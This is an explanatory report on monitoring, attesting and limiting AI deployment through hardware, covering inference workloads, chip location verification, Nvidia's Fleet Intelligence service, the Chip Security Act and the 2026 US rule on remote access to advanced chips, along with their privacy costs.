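# Monitoring, attesting and limiting AI deployment through hardware, and the privacy costs

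## How a deployed AI model uses hardware, and where it could be observed

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights. Inference is the use of those weights to produce an answer from new input, and a deployer is whoever runs the model for users, whether or not they trained it. Inference runs on accelerators, which are chips for AI arithmetic such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs or Google's TPUs. These chips sit in servers, usually in a data centre, which depends on a power supply and network cables. A government, cloud company or treaty partner can try to find out how people use a model, or to stop some of them from using it, at any of these points.

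Existing law mostly covers training rather than inference. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the EU AI Act, the since-revoked US Executive Order 14110 and the UK's voluntary code, and found no duties in them that apply to inference. Lawmakers focused on training because it used so many scarce chips and so much energy that, as Caputo (2025) points out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, regulators could track a few large companies and leave ordinary users alone. That is much harder with inference, because its purpose is to serve those users.

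### One request, from the account to the chip and back

Suppose an employee of a law firm signs in to a chatbot and asks it to summarise a client's medical file. The deployer's account system holds her e-mail address, her firm's payment details and her computer's internet address. This system is the identity layer, and the natural place for customer checks, which require a computing provider to find out who its customers are and who owns them.

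Her browser encrypts the text before it leaves her desk. The companies that carry it can record which two machines are connected, when, and how much data passes between them, but they cannot read the text.

That encryption ends at the deployer's front-end server. The medical file is then plain text on machines that belong to the deployer or to a cloud company that rents them out. Software on these machines can store the text, scan it for signs of abuse and add the deployer's instructions before it. The software then splits everything into tokens, which are numbered fragments of words, and passes them to the accelerators, usually together with other customers' requests. The accelerators hold the model's weights in memory and compute the answer. The server turns the resulting tokens back into words, encrypts them and sends them to her browser. The building that houses the machines supplies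 their electricity and removes their heat.

What an observer can learn about an AI deployment depends heavily on where they observe it from. Cloud companies already record each customer's chip type, chip-hours, links between chips, network traffic and power draw for billing and fraud detection, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). These records don't include the content being processed, such as a medical file. One company's records also show little about a customer that owns its servers or spreads its work over several providers.

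Inside the server, Nvidia's H100 accelerator has on-chip counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, traffic to other chips and power. Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering against a hostile operator, since firmware can access them and Nvidia meant them for debugging. An electricity meter reveals even less. An inspector could see from it that many chips are busy, but even a tamper-proof meter would not distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for power-based detection. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, notes that power meters and on-chip bandwidth monitors cannot be used to verify anything about the computation inside.

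An observer could therefore read the text of the medical file on the employee's computer, on the deployer's servers and in the accelerator's memory, but almost nowhere else. At most of the other layers, an observer could measure only quantities.

### Prefill and decode

The accelerator processes her request in two phases. In prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) likens this phase to training because of that parallelism and because the chip's arithmetic speed usually limits the speed of the work. In decode, the chip writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before it. The key-value cache connects the two phases. It stores intermediate results for every token so far, so the chip doesn't have to reprocess the prompt at each step, and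 it grows with the length of the conversation.

The H100's specifications show why decode is slow. Nvidia lists 80 GB of memory, a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second between the memory and the arithmetic units, and 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The last figure assumes sparsity, a technique that skips weights equal to zero. Without it, Nvidia's figure is 1,979 trillion. A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits (one byte) each takes up 70 GB, so it just fits in memory. To produce one token, the chip has to read all 70 GB, which takes about 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic requires roughly two operations per weight, or 140 billion, which the chip would finish in 0.07 milliseconds at peak speed. With a single user, the arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time.

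With a prompt of 1,000 tokens, arithmetic becomes the slower step. The chip still needs 21 milliseconds to read the weights, but it can use each weight for all thousand tokens, and the arithmetic takes 71 milliseconds even at peak speed. Measurements on real models show a similar gap. *FengHuang* (2025), which proposes a new memory system, reports that Qwen3, a Chinese open-weight model, moves roughly 100 times more data per operation in decode than in prefill.

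Deployers narrow the gap by batching, which means reading each weight once and using it for many customers. On the figures above, about 300 simultaneous requests would bring the H100's memory and arithmetic into balance. *SPAD* (2025), which proposes separate chips for prefill and decode, finds that large batches move decode towards the arithmetic limit, while very short prompts move prefill towards the memory-bandwidth limit. Batching cannot help with the key-value cache, though, because every customer has a different one. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that reading the cache stays bandwidth-bound at any batch size. Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, spend an even larger share of their time in decode, according to *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026).

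On counters and meters, heavy memory traffic with idle arithmetic units suggests decode. A chip whose arithmetic units are fully busy may be training a model or reading long prompts (prefill). Deployers often run prefill and decode on different servers, so a rack that does only prefill could be mistaken for a small training job. Ansari's hardware study reports classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, in data centres that cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against an operator who disguises the work.

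### How small a deployment can be

Memory capacity sets the minimum hardware for a model. One trillion weights at 8 bits each take 1,000 GB. A server commonly has eight accelerators. Eight H100s hold only 640 GB, but eight accelerators with 141 GB each, such as Nvidia's H200, hold 1,128 GB. The whole model then fits in one server, leaving about 128 GB for key-value caches. Many large models have a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's parts. This reduces the arithmetic, but the server still has to keep every part in memory.

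Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of accelerators. Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations. One H100 running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed, a reasonable assumption, would take about 8,000 years to perform that many, so finishing in three months would take around 32,000 of them. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw more than 22 megawatts. Eight such chips draw 5.6 kilowatts, about as much as two electric kettles.

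One server can handle only a limited number of users, so a company with hundreds of millions of them needs many copies of its model, and its data centres are as conspicuous as anyone's. But the copies need not be near each other or exchange data. A training run lasts weeks, as Ma and Patterson note, whereas a user expects a response within seconds, and requests arrive at all hours. Deployment can therefore be small, spread over many sites and countries, and continuous, with no single long run for an inspector to look for.

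The hardware needed to run a large model may shrink further. *HyPAIC* (2026) proposes a personal computer for trillion-parameter models, based on high-bandwidth flash, which stacks flash memory to make it fast enough to feed an accelerator. Ma and Patterson estimate roughly 512 GB per stack, so two stacks would hold the weights. The key-value cache would have to be stored elsewhere because rewriting wears out flash. The machine is so far only a proposal.

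The UN board argues for verifying AI through computing because large-scale development is detectable, and because people can count and withhold hardware in a way they cannot with data or algorithms. This argument holds well enough for inference at a big commercial service, but it is much weaker for inference on a single server, at least once the owner has the chips and a copy of the weights.

### Monitoring, attesting and limiting

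Monitoring means collecting information about how hardware is used. For example, a cloud company can add up each customer's chip-hours and flag any total that nears a legal threshold, without access to the customer's data or code.

Attesting means producing evidence that somebody else can check. For example, Google remotely verifies that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS.

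Limiting means restricting what the hardware will do. Under offline licensing, which CNAS also describes, a chip uses up a licence as it computes and slows down or switches off when the licence runs out.

Attestation by a chip starts from the chip's root of trust, a secret key and a small piece of code that the manufacturer fixes in the hardware. When the chip starts up, this code computes a short fingerprint of the next piece of software before letting it run, and that software does the same for the piece after it. A remote party then sends the chip a random number, which prevents the reuse of an old answer. The chip signs the number and the fingerprints with its key, and this signed statement is the attestation. The remote party checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and the fingerprints against those of the software it expects. The attestation identifies the chip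 and the software on it, but doesn't establish whether that software deserves trust.

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. The industry calls the use of TEEs confidential computing, and Nvidia describes the H100 as the first accelerator to support it. If the law firm's software encrypts the medical file so that only the protected area can decrypt it, the file passes through the front-end server unread.

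Limits on quantity need a unit, and US export control uses total processing performance, or TPP. The US Commerce Department rewrote its control-list entry for advanced chips, 3A090, around this measure in 2023, in a rule that appeared as the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second, and the bit length is that of the numbers it multiplies. Each step contains a multiplication and an addition, which manufacturers count as two operations. TPP is therefore the advertised speed without sparsity, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length. For the H100 that makes 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. At 16 bits the speed halves and the length doubles, so the result is the same.

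A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under heading 3A090.a, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). The H100's TPP is more than three times that. The TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual values, so the threshold of 12 million in the US rule of November 2026 on remote access, which the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes, corresponds to about 758 H100s. The TPP formula leaves out memory bandwidth. Decode depends on bandwidth far more than on arithmetic, so a chip with a modest TPP can still be good at serving a model.

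### Three interests that observation can harm

The employee's request contains personal content, and the client, who never signed in to the service, has the most to lose if it is exposed. Ansari's *Beyond Training* makes the general point that checking individual queries directly affects users' privacy, unlike checking training runs. The risk is greatest on the deployer's servers and in their logs, where the text is readable.

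Operators' most important commercial secret is the model's weights, because a rival with a copy and enough hardware could run the model. A competitor could also learn from chip-hours and power curves how many chips a company has and how busy they are, though neither would reveal anything about the client's health. User privacy and operator secrecy therefore need protection at different layers.

States want data sovereignty, the power to decide whose law and control their data and computing fall under. A ministry that uses a foreign company's servers has given up some of that control before anyone starts monitoring, and inspection can take away more. The UN board warns that disclosing even basic facts, such as location or computing capacity, could reveal other strategically sensitive information, and it expects some states to resist verification for that reason.

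How much harm a mechanism does depends a good deal on its design. CNAS, a think tank, contrasts two pieces of security hardware. Apple's Secure Enclave lets only legitimate firmware and operating systems start on a device, and CNAS credits it with putting the customer's privacy first. The US National Security Agency's Clipper chip had a built-in back door that gave government officials access to private data.

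Whether a mechanism works also depends on who deploys the model. Ansari's *Beyond Training* rates twenty ways of governing inference. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial production, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that deploys the model itself. The law firm's client could therefore lose some privacy to a monitoring scheme that still misses the deployer a treaty partner worries about most.

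## Checking where chips are: Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act

US export controls depend on where an accelerator is. A company in Malaysia can lawfully own Nvidia chips that nobody may sell to a company in China, so a Chinese buyer has a reason to get them through Malaysia. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual route, as explained by Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). A shell company or distributor imports the chips legally into a third country, someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. Grunewald says shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 at once.

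Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any such diversion. By 3 December 2026 he had changed his mind. He told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026), and he spoke of leaks in the supply chain between the company and its customers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the controls, has few resources for tracking chips through it. If chips could prove their location remotely, the bureau would have to send inspectors to far fewer places.

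### Measuring distance by delay

GPS is poorly suited to locating chips because its signals are too weak to reach inside a data centre and are easy to fake. A popular alternative is to measure delay. The chip goes through much the same exchange as in attestation, and the other side times it.

The verifier needs a landmark, a trusted server at a known place. The landmark sends the chip a random number and times how long the chip takes to return it signed. Only this chip's key could have produced the signature, and only after the number arrived, so the signal must have travelled to the chip and back within the measured time.

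Light in ordinary glass fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. This gives an upper limit on the chip's distance from the landmark:

distance ≤ 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds allows at most 5 milliseconds each way, so at 200 km per millisecond the chip is no more than 1,000 km away. A cautious verifier would use 300 km per millisecond, the speed of light in a vacuum, because signals in microwave links and hollow fibres travel almost that fast. This raises the limit to 1,500 km.

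An operator can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so cheating can only make the chip look farther away than it is. This suits export control, where the verifier mainly wants to rule out that a chip is in China. Kuala Lumpur is about 1,900 km from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province. A chip that replies to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds is therefore outside China, even on the cautious assumption.

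On real networks the estimate is coarser. Cables follow coasts and roads, traffic often detours through a distant exchange point, routers add delays, and the chip needs time to sign. If a chip is 300 km from the landmark in a straight line but the cable between them is 600 km long, the round trip through the fibre takes 6 milliseconds. If the routers and the signing add another 4, the total of 10 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 1,000 km, more than three times the real distance. The verifier can repeat the test and keep the fastest answer, which removes the effect of congestion but not of the detour. Using more landmarks also helps, since the chip must be within the maximum distance calculated for each one.

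The method is weakest near a border. Hanoi is roughly 150 km from China, so a landmark there would have to receive a chip's reply within 1.5 milliseconds, including the time taken to sign it, to show that the chip was still in Vietnam. Under the cautious assumption, the limit would be 1 millisecond.

This also depends on the key staying inside the chip. A smuggler who copied the key could put the copy on a computer in Malaysia, which would answer the landmark for the chip while the chip was running in Shenzhen.

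### Tests and costs

There is little public evidence on how well delay checks work with AI chips. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100, with servers from Google's Cloud Run service as landmarks, but gives no accuracy figures. Nvidia privately showed its own version in 2025. A company official said it would estimate the chip's location from delays between the chip and Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World. Nvidia's published documents for the resulting product give no error margin either.

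Nvidia's version may be weaker than the strict limit described above. According to a summary of The Register's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location*, it compares response times with a table of expected values. Suppose the nearest Nvidia server were in Tokyo and the table gave 70 milliseconds for Kuala Lumpur. A chip in Shanghai is much closer to Tokyo, so its operator could delay every answer to 70 milliseconds to make the chip appear to be in Kuala Lumpur. A server in or near Kuala Lumpur would defeat this trick, because the chip in Shanghai could not answer it fast enough. It therefore matters a good deal how densely Nvidia's servers are distributed, and Nvidia has not described its network in enough detail for outsiders to judge.

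A denser network would not be expensive. Transformer cites IAPS estimates of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The firmware update for the chips might cost less than $1 million. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from sales of its less advanced chips to the China region in the three months to October 2026. The upper IAPS estimate for a full year of landmarks is about half a percent of that. The H100 demonstration used Google servers, which suggests that verifiers could also rent existing machines.

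The timeline is more contentious. Major changes to a chip's design take two or three years, so some critics of a legal requirement considered a 180-day deadline unrealistic. But James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows its processors already contain the necessary key. If he is right, most of the work is in software, and an IAPS estimate of as little as six months looks plausible.

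### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Nvidia's work led to Fleet Intelligence, an optional service that the company announced in December 2025 to let data-centre operators monitor the health of their chips. Customers install an agent, a small program on each server that sends measurements to a cloud service managed by Nvidia. Operators can then see their whole fleet on a dashboard, with warnings about overheating, faults or idle machines. The service is free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of Nvidia's data-centre chips. The agent can only read data, not change a server's settings, and Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can check this.

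Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what the agent gathers and why. The agent sends descriptions of the machine once or whenever they change, and repeats measurements continually. The list includes no prompts, answers, or names of models or end users, but an outsider could draw conclusions about the operator's business from many of the items.

| Item | Nvidia's stated use | What an outsider could infer |
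|---|---|---|
| Serial number of each chip | Warranty and inventory | Whether a chip sold to one company is now running at another |
| Public internet address | Tracing outside access | A rough location, unless the operator routes the traffic through another country |
| Chip memory in use | Scheduling and alerts | An upper limit on the size of the model loaded |
| Activity of the tensor cores, the chip's units for AI arithmetic | Analysing deep-learning programs | How busy the chip is with AI work |
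| Activity of the memory interface | Finding work limited by memory bandwidth | Whether the load looks like decode |
| Power draw and total energy | Billing and power policy | When the operator is busy and by how much |

Nvidia describes busy memory with only moderately busy processing units as a sign that work is limited by memory bandwidth. Decode produces much the same pattern. The agent also reports integer and 16-bit tensor work separately, and Nvidia recommends the integer figure for tuning inference with compressed models. Someone with access to the telemetry could therefore make a fair guess at whether a cluster was serving users or training, but could not tell who the users were.

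The service keeps the data for 365 days by default, but customers can change the period, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*. They can also download an inventory of their machines as a spreadsheet. The agent also has an offline mode that writes its measurements to local files (Nvidia, 2026).

The service also uses attestation to check each chip's firmware once a day or on demand, and Nvidia's verification service returns a pass or a fail. Attestation works only on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. On the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, the agent collects telemetry but cannot attest. This is a serious gap for an anti-smuggling tool, because vendors have openly sold H100s at a market in Shenzhen, according to a New York Times report cited by Transformer. The H100 demonstration suggests that the hardware could do more than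 the service now uses it for.

The location check is harder to find in these documents. The published list of data has no field for geography and no measurement of delay. The dashboard sorts machines into "compute zones", such as a data centre or a country, but new machines appear as unassigned and the customer assigns each one by hand, so a zone records where the operator claims a machine is. Nvidia could still measure delays from its own servers, as its official described in 2025, without listing them among the data that the agent collects. Until Nvidia explains its method, outsiders cannot tell how reliable its location evidence is when an operator wants to deceive the company.

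### From an option to a condition

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make the service compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI computing. The service already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*. Nvidia said that it would also check customers' sites after delivery to make sure the chips had stayed where they were allowed to be.

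The stated purpose is to support audits by the Commerce Department. Nvidia's press release, as quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, describes a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Under that description, the neocloud would supply the evidence about itself. But data still routinely goes to Nvidia, which would have its own record to check against the customer's account.

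TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or how location will be checked during an audit. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company has not disclosed any enforcement procedures or penalties. Nvidia can refuse to sell more chips to a customer that does not comply, which gives a neocloud that hopes to grow a reason to comply but would not deter a shell company that plans to disappear after one purchase.

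Another weakness is that the agent runs on the operator's own server and its source code is public. Nvidia says that the chip signs the firmware fingerprints, but does not say that it signs the rest of the telemetry. A dishonest operator with full control of the server might therefore alter the agent's reports of power or network address before they were sent. The signed fingerprints are harder to forge, but they describe only the chip's firmware and would look the same in Malaysia and in China.

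### Chips that do not answer

Smuggled chips are a more basic problem, because their new owner has no reason to install the agent or let the chips respond to a landmark, and nothing forces a chip to respond. The verifier has to start with a list of the chips that should be responding and look for the ones that are missing.

If a neocloud has bought 10,000 chips and 9,600 respond regularly from the right area, the other 400 may have been smuggled to Shenzhen. They may also be spares in a storeroom, back at the factory for repair, or installed in a hall that has no electricity yet. A chip without power cannot sign a response, so a regulator could hardly treat missing responses as proof of smuggling. Yet 400 chips are enough for 50 servers with eight chips each, and with chips like the H200, each server could hold a model with a trillion weights.

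The list of missing serial numbers is still useful. BIS could send an inspector to count those 400 chips instead of sampling from all 10,000, and Nvidia could withhold the next delivery until the customer accounted for them. A rule requiring every chip to respond at least once a month, for example, would shorten the time a diversion could go unnoticed. It would also pressure operators to power up their spares. Location checks work best when they help inspectors choose which sites to visit.

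Alarms can also come too late. If smugglers divert chips in transit, before any data centre has registered them, the chips never send a first response from the expected location. The only alarm is then the missing registration, and by that time the chips may have been in China for weeks.

### The Chip Security Act

Nvidia's requirement is company policy, so Nvidia can change it. The Chip Security Act would make checks of this kind a legal requirement. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, were among the sponsors of a matching House bill. In its AI Action Plan that July, the White House also called on the government to explore location verification for advanced chips.

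The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. That version would require the Commerce Department to set up location verification for advanced AI chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Manufacturers would have to report credible information that their chips might be going to unauthorised users, and the department would study further safeguards against theft and misuse. Earlier in March, the Justice Department had charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, which helped the bill's supporters make their case.

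The bill then moved towards a vote as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law on military policy. Attaching it there helps, since Congress has passed that law every year for half a century. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that by November the Senate's version contained the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports. The House had passed a version with no comparable provisions, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), so negotiators from the two chambers had to resolve the difference. The Trump administration discussed the three bills with lawmakers but did not endorse them.

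Senator Tim Scott, the last congressional leader whose consent was needed, agreed on 3 December to include all three bills in the final text. Eastland, who reported this from unnamed sources, added that the bills had changed only minimally. When she wrote, Congress had not released or passed the final package, so the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law but not yet in force.

By her account, the Commerce Department would have to require either location tracking or a mechanism for "inventory monitoring" that can prevent diversion for advanced chips sent abroad. A delay check produces evidence that doesn't depend on the operator's honesty, whereas an inventory can be little more than a list the operator fills in. If the final wording allows either, Fleet Intelligence might satisfy the law without measuring distance, and how much the Act achieves would depend on the department's detailed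 rules.

Both kinds of mechanism deter diversion through the consequences the buyer and seller face afterwards. They don't prevent it, because a chip that reports its location still works wherever it is.

### Privacy and foreign trust

Supporters argue that a delay check reveals very little. It shows only that a chip is within some hundreds of kilometres of the landmark. That is usually enough to identify the country or rule out another, but far too imprecise to identify a building. The check needs no access to anything the chip is processing. If a law firm's employee used a model on that chip to summarise a medical file, the check would not involve the file, the summary or her account. Considered only as a distance measurement, it is about the mildest form of monitoring anyone has proposed for AI hardware.

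The same argument does not cover Fleet Intelligence, whose data include internet addresses, serial numbers and up to a year of detailed load curves. These data still reveal nothing about the medical file, but they show Nvidia in detail how busy a neocloud is and how quickly it is expanding, and Nvidia also supplies that neocloud's competitors. A regulator that needs to know only which country a chip is in could require a signed answer to a landmark and leave the load curves with the operator. The agent has an offline mode, so the software does not need to send everything to Nvidia.

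Foreign governments worry instead about who controls the equipment. In July 2025, two months after the Act's introduction, China's cyberspace regulator asked Nvidia whether verification features could serve as back doors that gave the United States access to secure systems. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reported in August that Nvidia said its chips have no back doors or kill switches (which would disable a chip remotely) and should not have any.

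Nvidia's reply is sound on the narrow technical point. Signing a random number requires neither a back door nor a way to switch the chip off, and Transformer observes that the Act doesn't require them either. The regulator's suspicion still has some basis. A location check gives foreign officials a reason to contact chips inside another country's data centres, and it may require a firmware update from the American manufacturer. A customer that does not trust the manufacturer has to take the update's contents on faith. In its report on the planned software, *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, Tom's Hardware said it was unclear whether Nvidia could remotely disable a chip found in a prohibited region.

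Chipmakers emphasized this lack of trust. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other industry bodies urged the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider what they called burdensome tracking requirements, and to have experts review their feasibility before legislating. An industry group that includes Nvidia also called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. The technical objection reflected a commercial concern that buyers abroad might come to see American chips as surveillance tools and turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. The United States would then lose both the sales and any ability to check the chips those buyers use.

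Nvidia's November 2026 announcement weakened the claim that verifying chips' locations is infeasible, because the company requires its customers to do so for government audits. However, it has still not published evidence of how accurately it can verify location. The commercial objection is harder to dismiss. Transformer reported in 2025 that Huawei's chips were far behind Nvidia's in quality and scale. This limited buyers' alternatives, but they gain more as Chinese chips improve. The Act's supporters would do well to keep the required data to a minimum, because a buyer in Malaysia or France has much less to fear from a country-level check than from a continuous data feed to an American company.

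### Location, model and user

Even a perfect location check would not show which model a chip is running or for whom. An accelerator in Kuala Lumpur responds to a landmark in the same way whether it serves a licensed commercial model, an open-weight model without safeguards or a stolen copy. If the operator rents it to a Chinese company, the company's staff can use it from Beijing over an ordinary internet connection while the chip stays in its authorised place. Huang's "leakages" concern hardware that crosses a border, which renting does not involve. Only the data centre's customer checks could reveal who the renter is.

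## The US rule on remote access to AI computing: data centres that must know their customers

Until November 2026, it seemed legal for a Chinese company to rent accelerators in Malaysia. In October 2023 the Commerce Department had restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, but the rule did not mention renting out their computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts, and data centres there sold computing time to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls such cloud access a path of least resistance for companies that cannot import the chips.

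The department responded with an interim final rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). An interim final rule is binding while the agency is still collecting comments. This one took effect on 19 November 2026, and the comment period runs until 19 January 2027. Its main new provision is section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations.

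### What triggers a licence

Section 744.24 applies to anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre outside the United States. The supplier needs a licence if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country in Group D:5. Group D:5 is the US list of arms-embargoed states, which has about two dozen members, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot avoid the licence requirement simply by not asking who the data centre's customers are.

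Suppose a cloud company in Osaka orders 2,000 H200s from a server maker. It plans to rent 500 of them to the Tokyo subsidiary of a games company in Shanghai, and 300 to a start-up in Singapore that is training a model for a bank in Beijing. The subsidiary's chips count because its parent is Chinese, and the start-up's count because its client is. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the control extends to unrestricted customers that train models for a restricted company or provide models to one. The 800 chips have a combined TPP of about 12.7 million, so the server maker needs a licence. If the start-up's client were in Paris, only the subsidiary's 500 chips would count, with a combined TPP of 7.9 million, and the server maker could ship without a licence.

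This example adds the two customers' totals together. The law firm WilmerHale reads the threshold the same way in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises data centres to track the total for each customer group. If BIS counted that way, neither customer in Osaka would reach the threshold.

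The control still applies after the chips are delivered. If the Osaka company served only Japanese customers at first and took on the other two a year later, BIS would treat the change of use as a transfer within Japan, even though the chips had stayed in place. The cloud company would then need the licence itself. WilmerHale notes that this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the hardware, and that data centres run by American companies get no exception.

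BIS decides applications case by case. That is milder than its policy on direct sales to restricted countries, where it presumes that it will refuse most applications, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). BIS also exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, provided the supplier reports the arrangement. The exemption does not cover systems that generate text, images or software, such as a chatbot that recommends shoes.

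The rule's text does not cover data centres in the United States, because the chips installed there have not been exported. Section 744.24 would therefore not stop the games company from renting a thousand chips in Virginia.

### The duty to ask about owners

To show that it lacked knowledge, a supplier must obtain information about the data centre's customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. Those checks must cover whether persons in a restricted country directly or indirectly own or control any customer. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. In the example, the server maker has to know something about the Osaka company's customers, and the Osaka company about the start-up's clients.

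The duty to ask about control goes further than the licence trigger, which depends on headquarters. According to the National Law Review, BIS wants to prevent companies from escaping the rule through restructurings or spin-offs. For example, a Shanghai company could move its head office to Singapore while its shareholders in Shanghai keep all their votes. An ownership check would find those shareholders, but it is less clear what the supplier should do next. According to Holland & Knight, the note on customer checks appears to widen the meaning of "ultimate parent" to include control. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) simply describes companies owned or controlled from a restricted country as covered, and a cautious supplier will probably treat them that way.

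### Ninety days and five countries

Data centres that were already serving restricted companies on this scale must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Applying by then is not enough, so meeting the deadline depends on how quickly BIS decides. The rule refers here to a "significant" volume of computing without defining it, though A&O Shearman expects this to include anything above 12 million TPP. The regulation exempts recommender systems, but Katten notes that the preamble gives their operators only the same 90 days before they too need a licence.

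A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt, but their suppliers must send BIS a monthly report. According to the National Law Review's summary, the report covers the parties and their ultimate parents, any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

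This exemption matters for data sovereignty. An American cloud company can order chips for a site in Kuala Lumpur without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for the US government to grant one. A Malaysian ministry that wants its data on domestically owned servers may therefore find that option slower and less certain than using an American provider.

BIS also threatens import restrictions or a lower status in the export-control system for governments that tolerate evasion. Malaysia has begun to collect more information of its own, and its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

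### What 12 million TPP can run

According to the National Law Review, the threshold of 758 H100s is equivalent to 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 574 of AMD's MI325Xs. With eight chips per server, it takes 95 H100 servers to cross the threshold.

This limit is tight for training. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which Executive Order 14110 required a report, would take 757 H100s more than ten years. A restricted company could use that many chips to adapt an existing model, but not to train a new frontier model in any useful time.

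The limit is much looser for inference, partly because TPP does not measure memory. The table below shows the largest fleet of eight-chip servers that stays under the threshold.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Servers below the threshold | Memory per server | Memory in the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 94 | 640 GB | 60 TB |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 94 | 1,128 GB | 106 TB |
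| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 71 | 2,048 GB | 145 TB |

A model with a trillion 8-bit weights needs two H100 servers, so the H100 fleet could run 47 copies. The H200 fleet could run 94, one in each server, although the regulations treat the two chips as equally powerful. The AMD fleet could run 71 copies, with about a terabyte left in each server for key-value caches.

By a rough calculation, the H200 fleet could produce up to 35 million answers a day, each 500 tokens long. Each H200 reads its memory at 4.8 terabytes per second, so a server with eight of them needs about 26 milliseconds to read all the weights, plus about 3 to read full caches. If a conversation's cache takes up 2 GB, the server has room for 64 conversations and can write about 34 tokens per second in each. The 94 servers together would then produce roughly 200,000 tokens per second. A real service would produce fewer answers,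 because it also has to process prompts and because demand drops at night.

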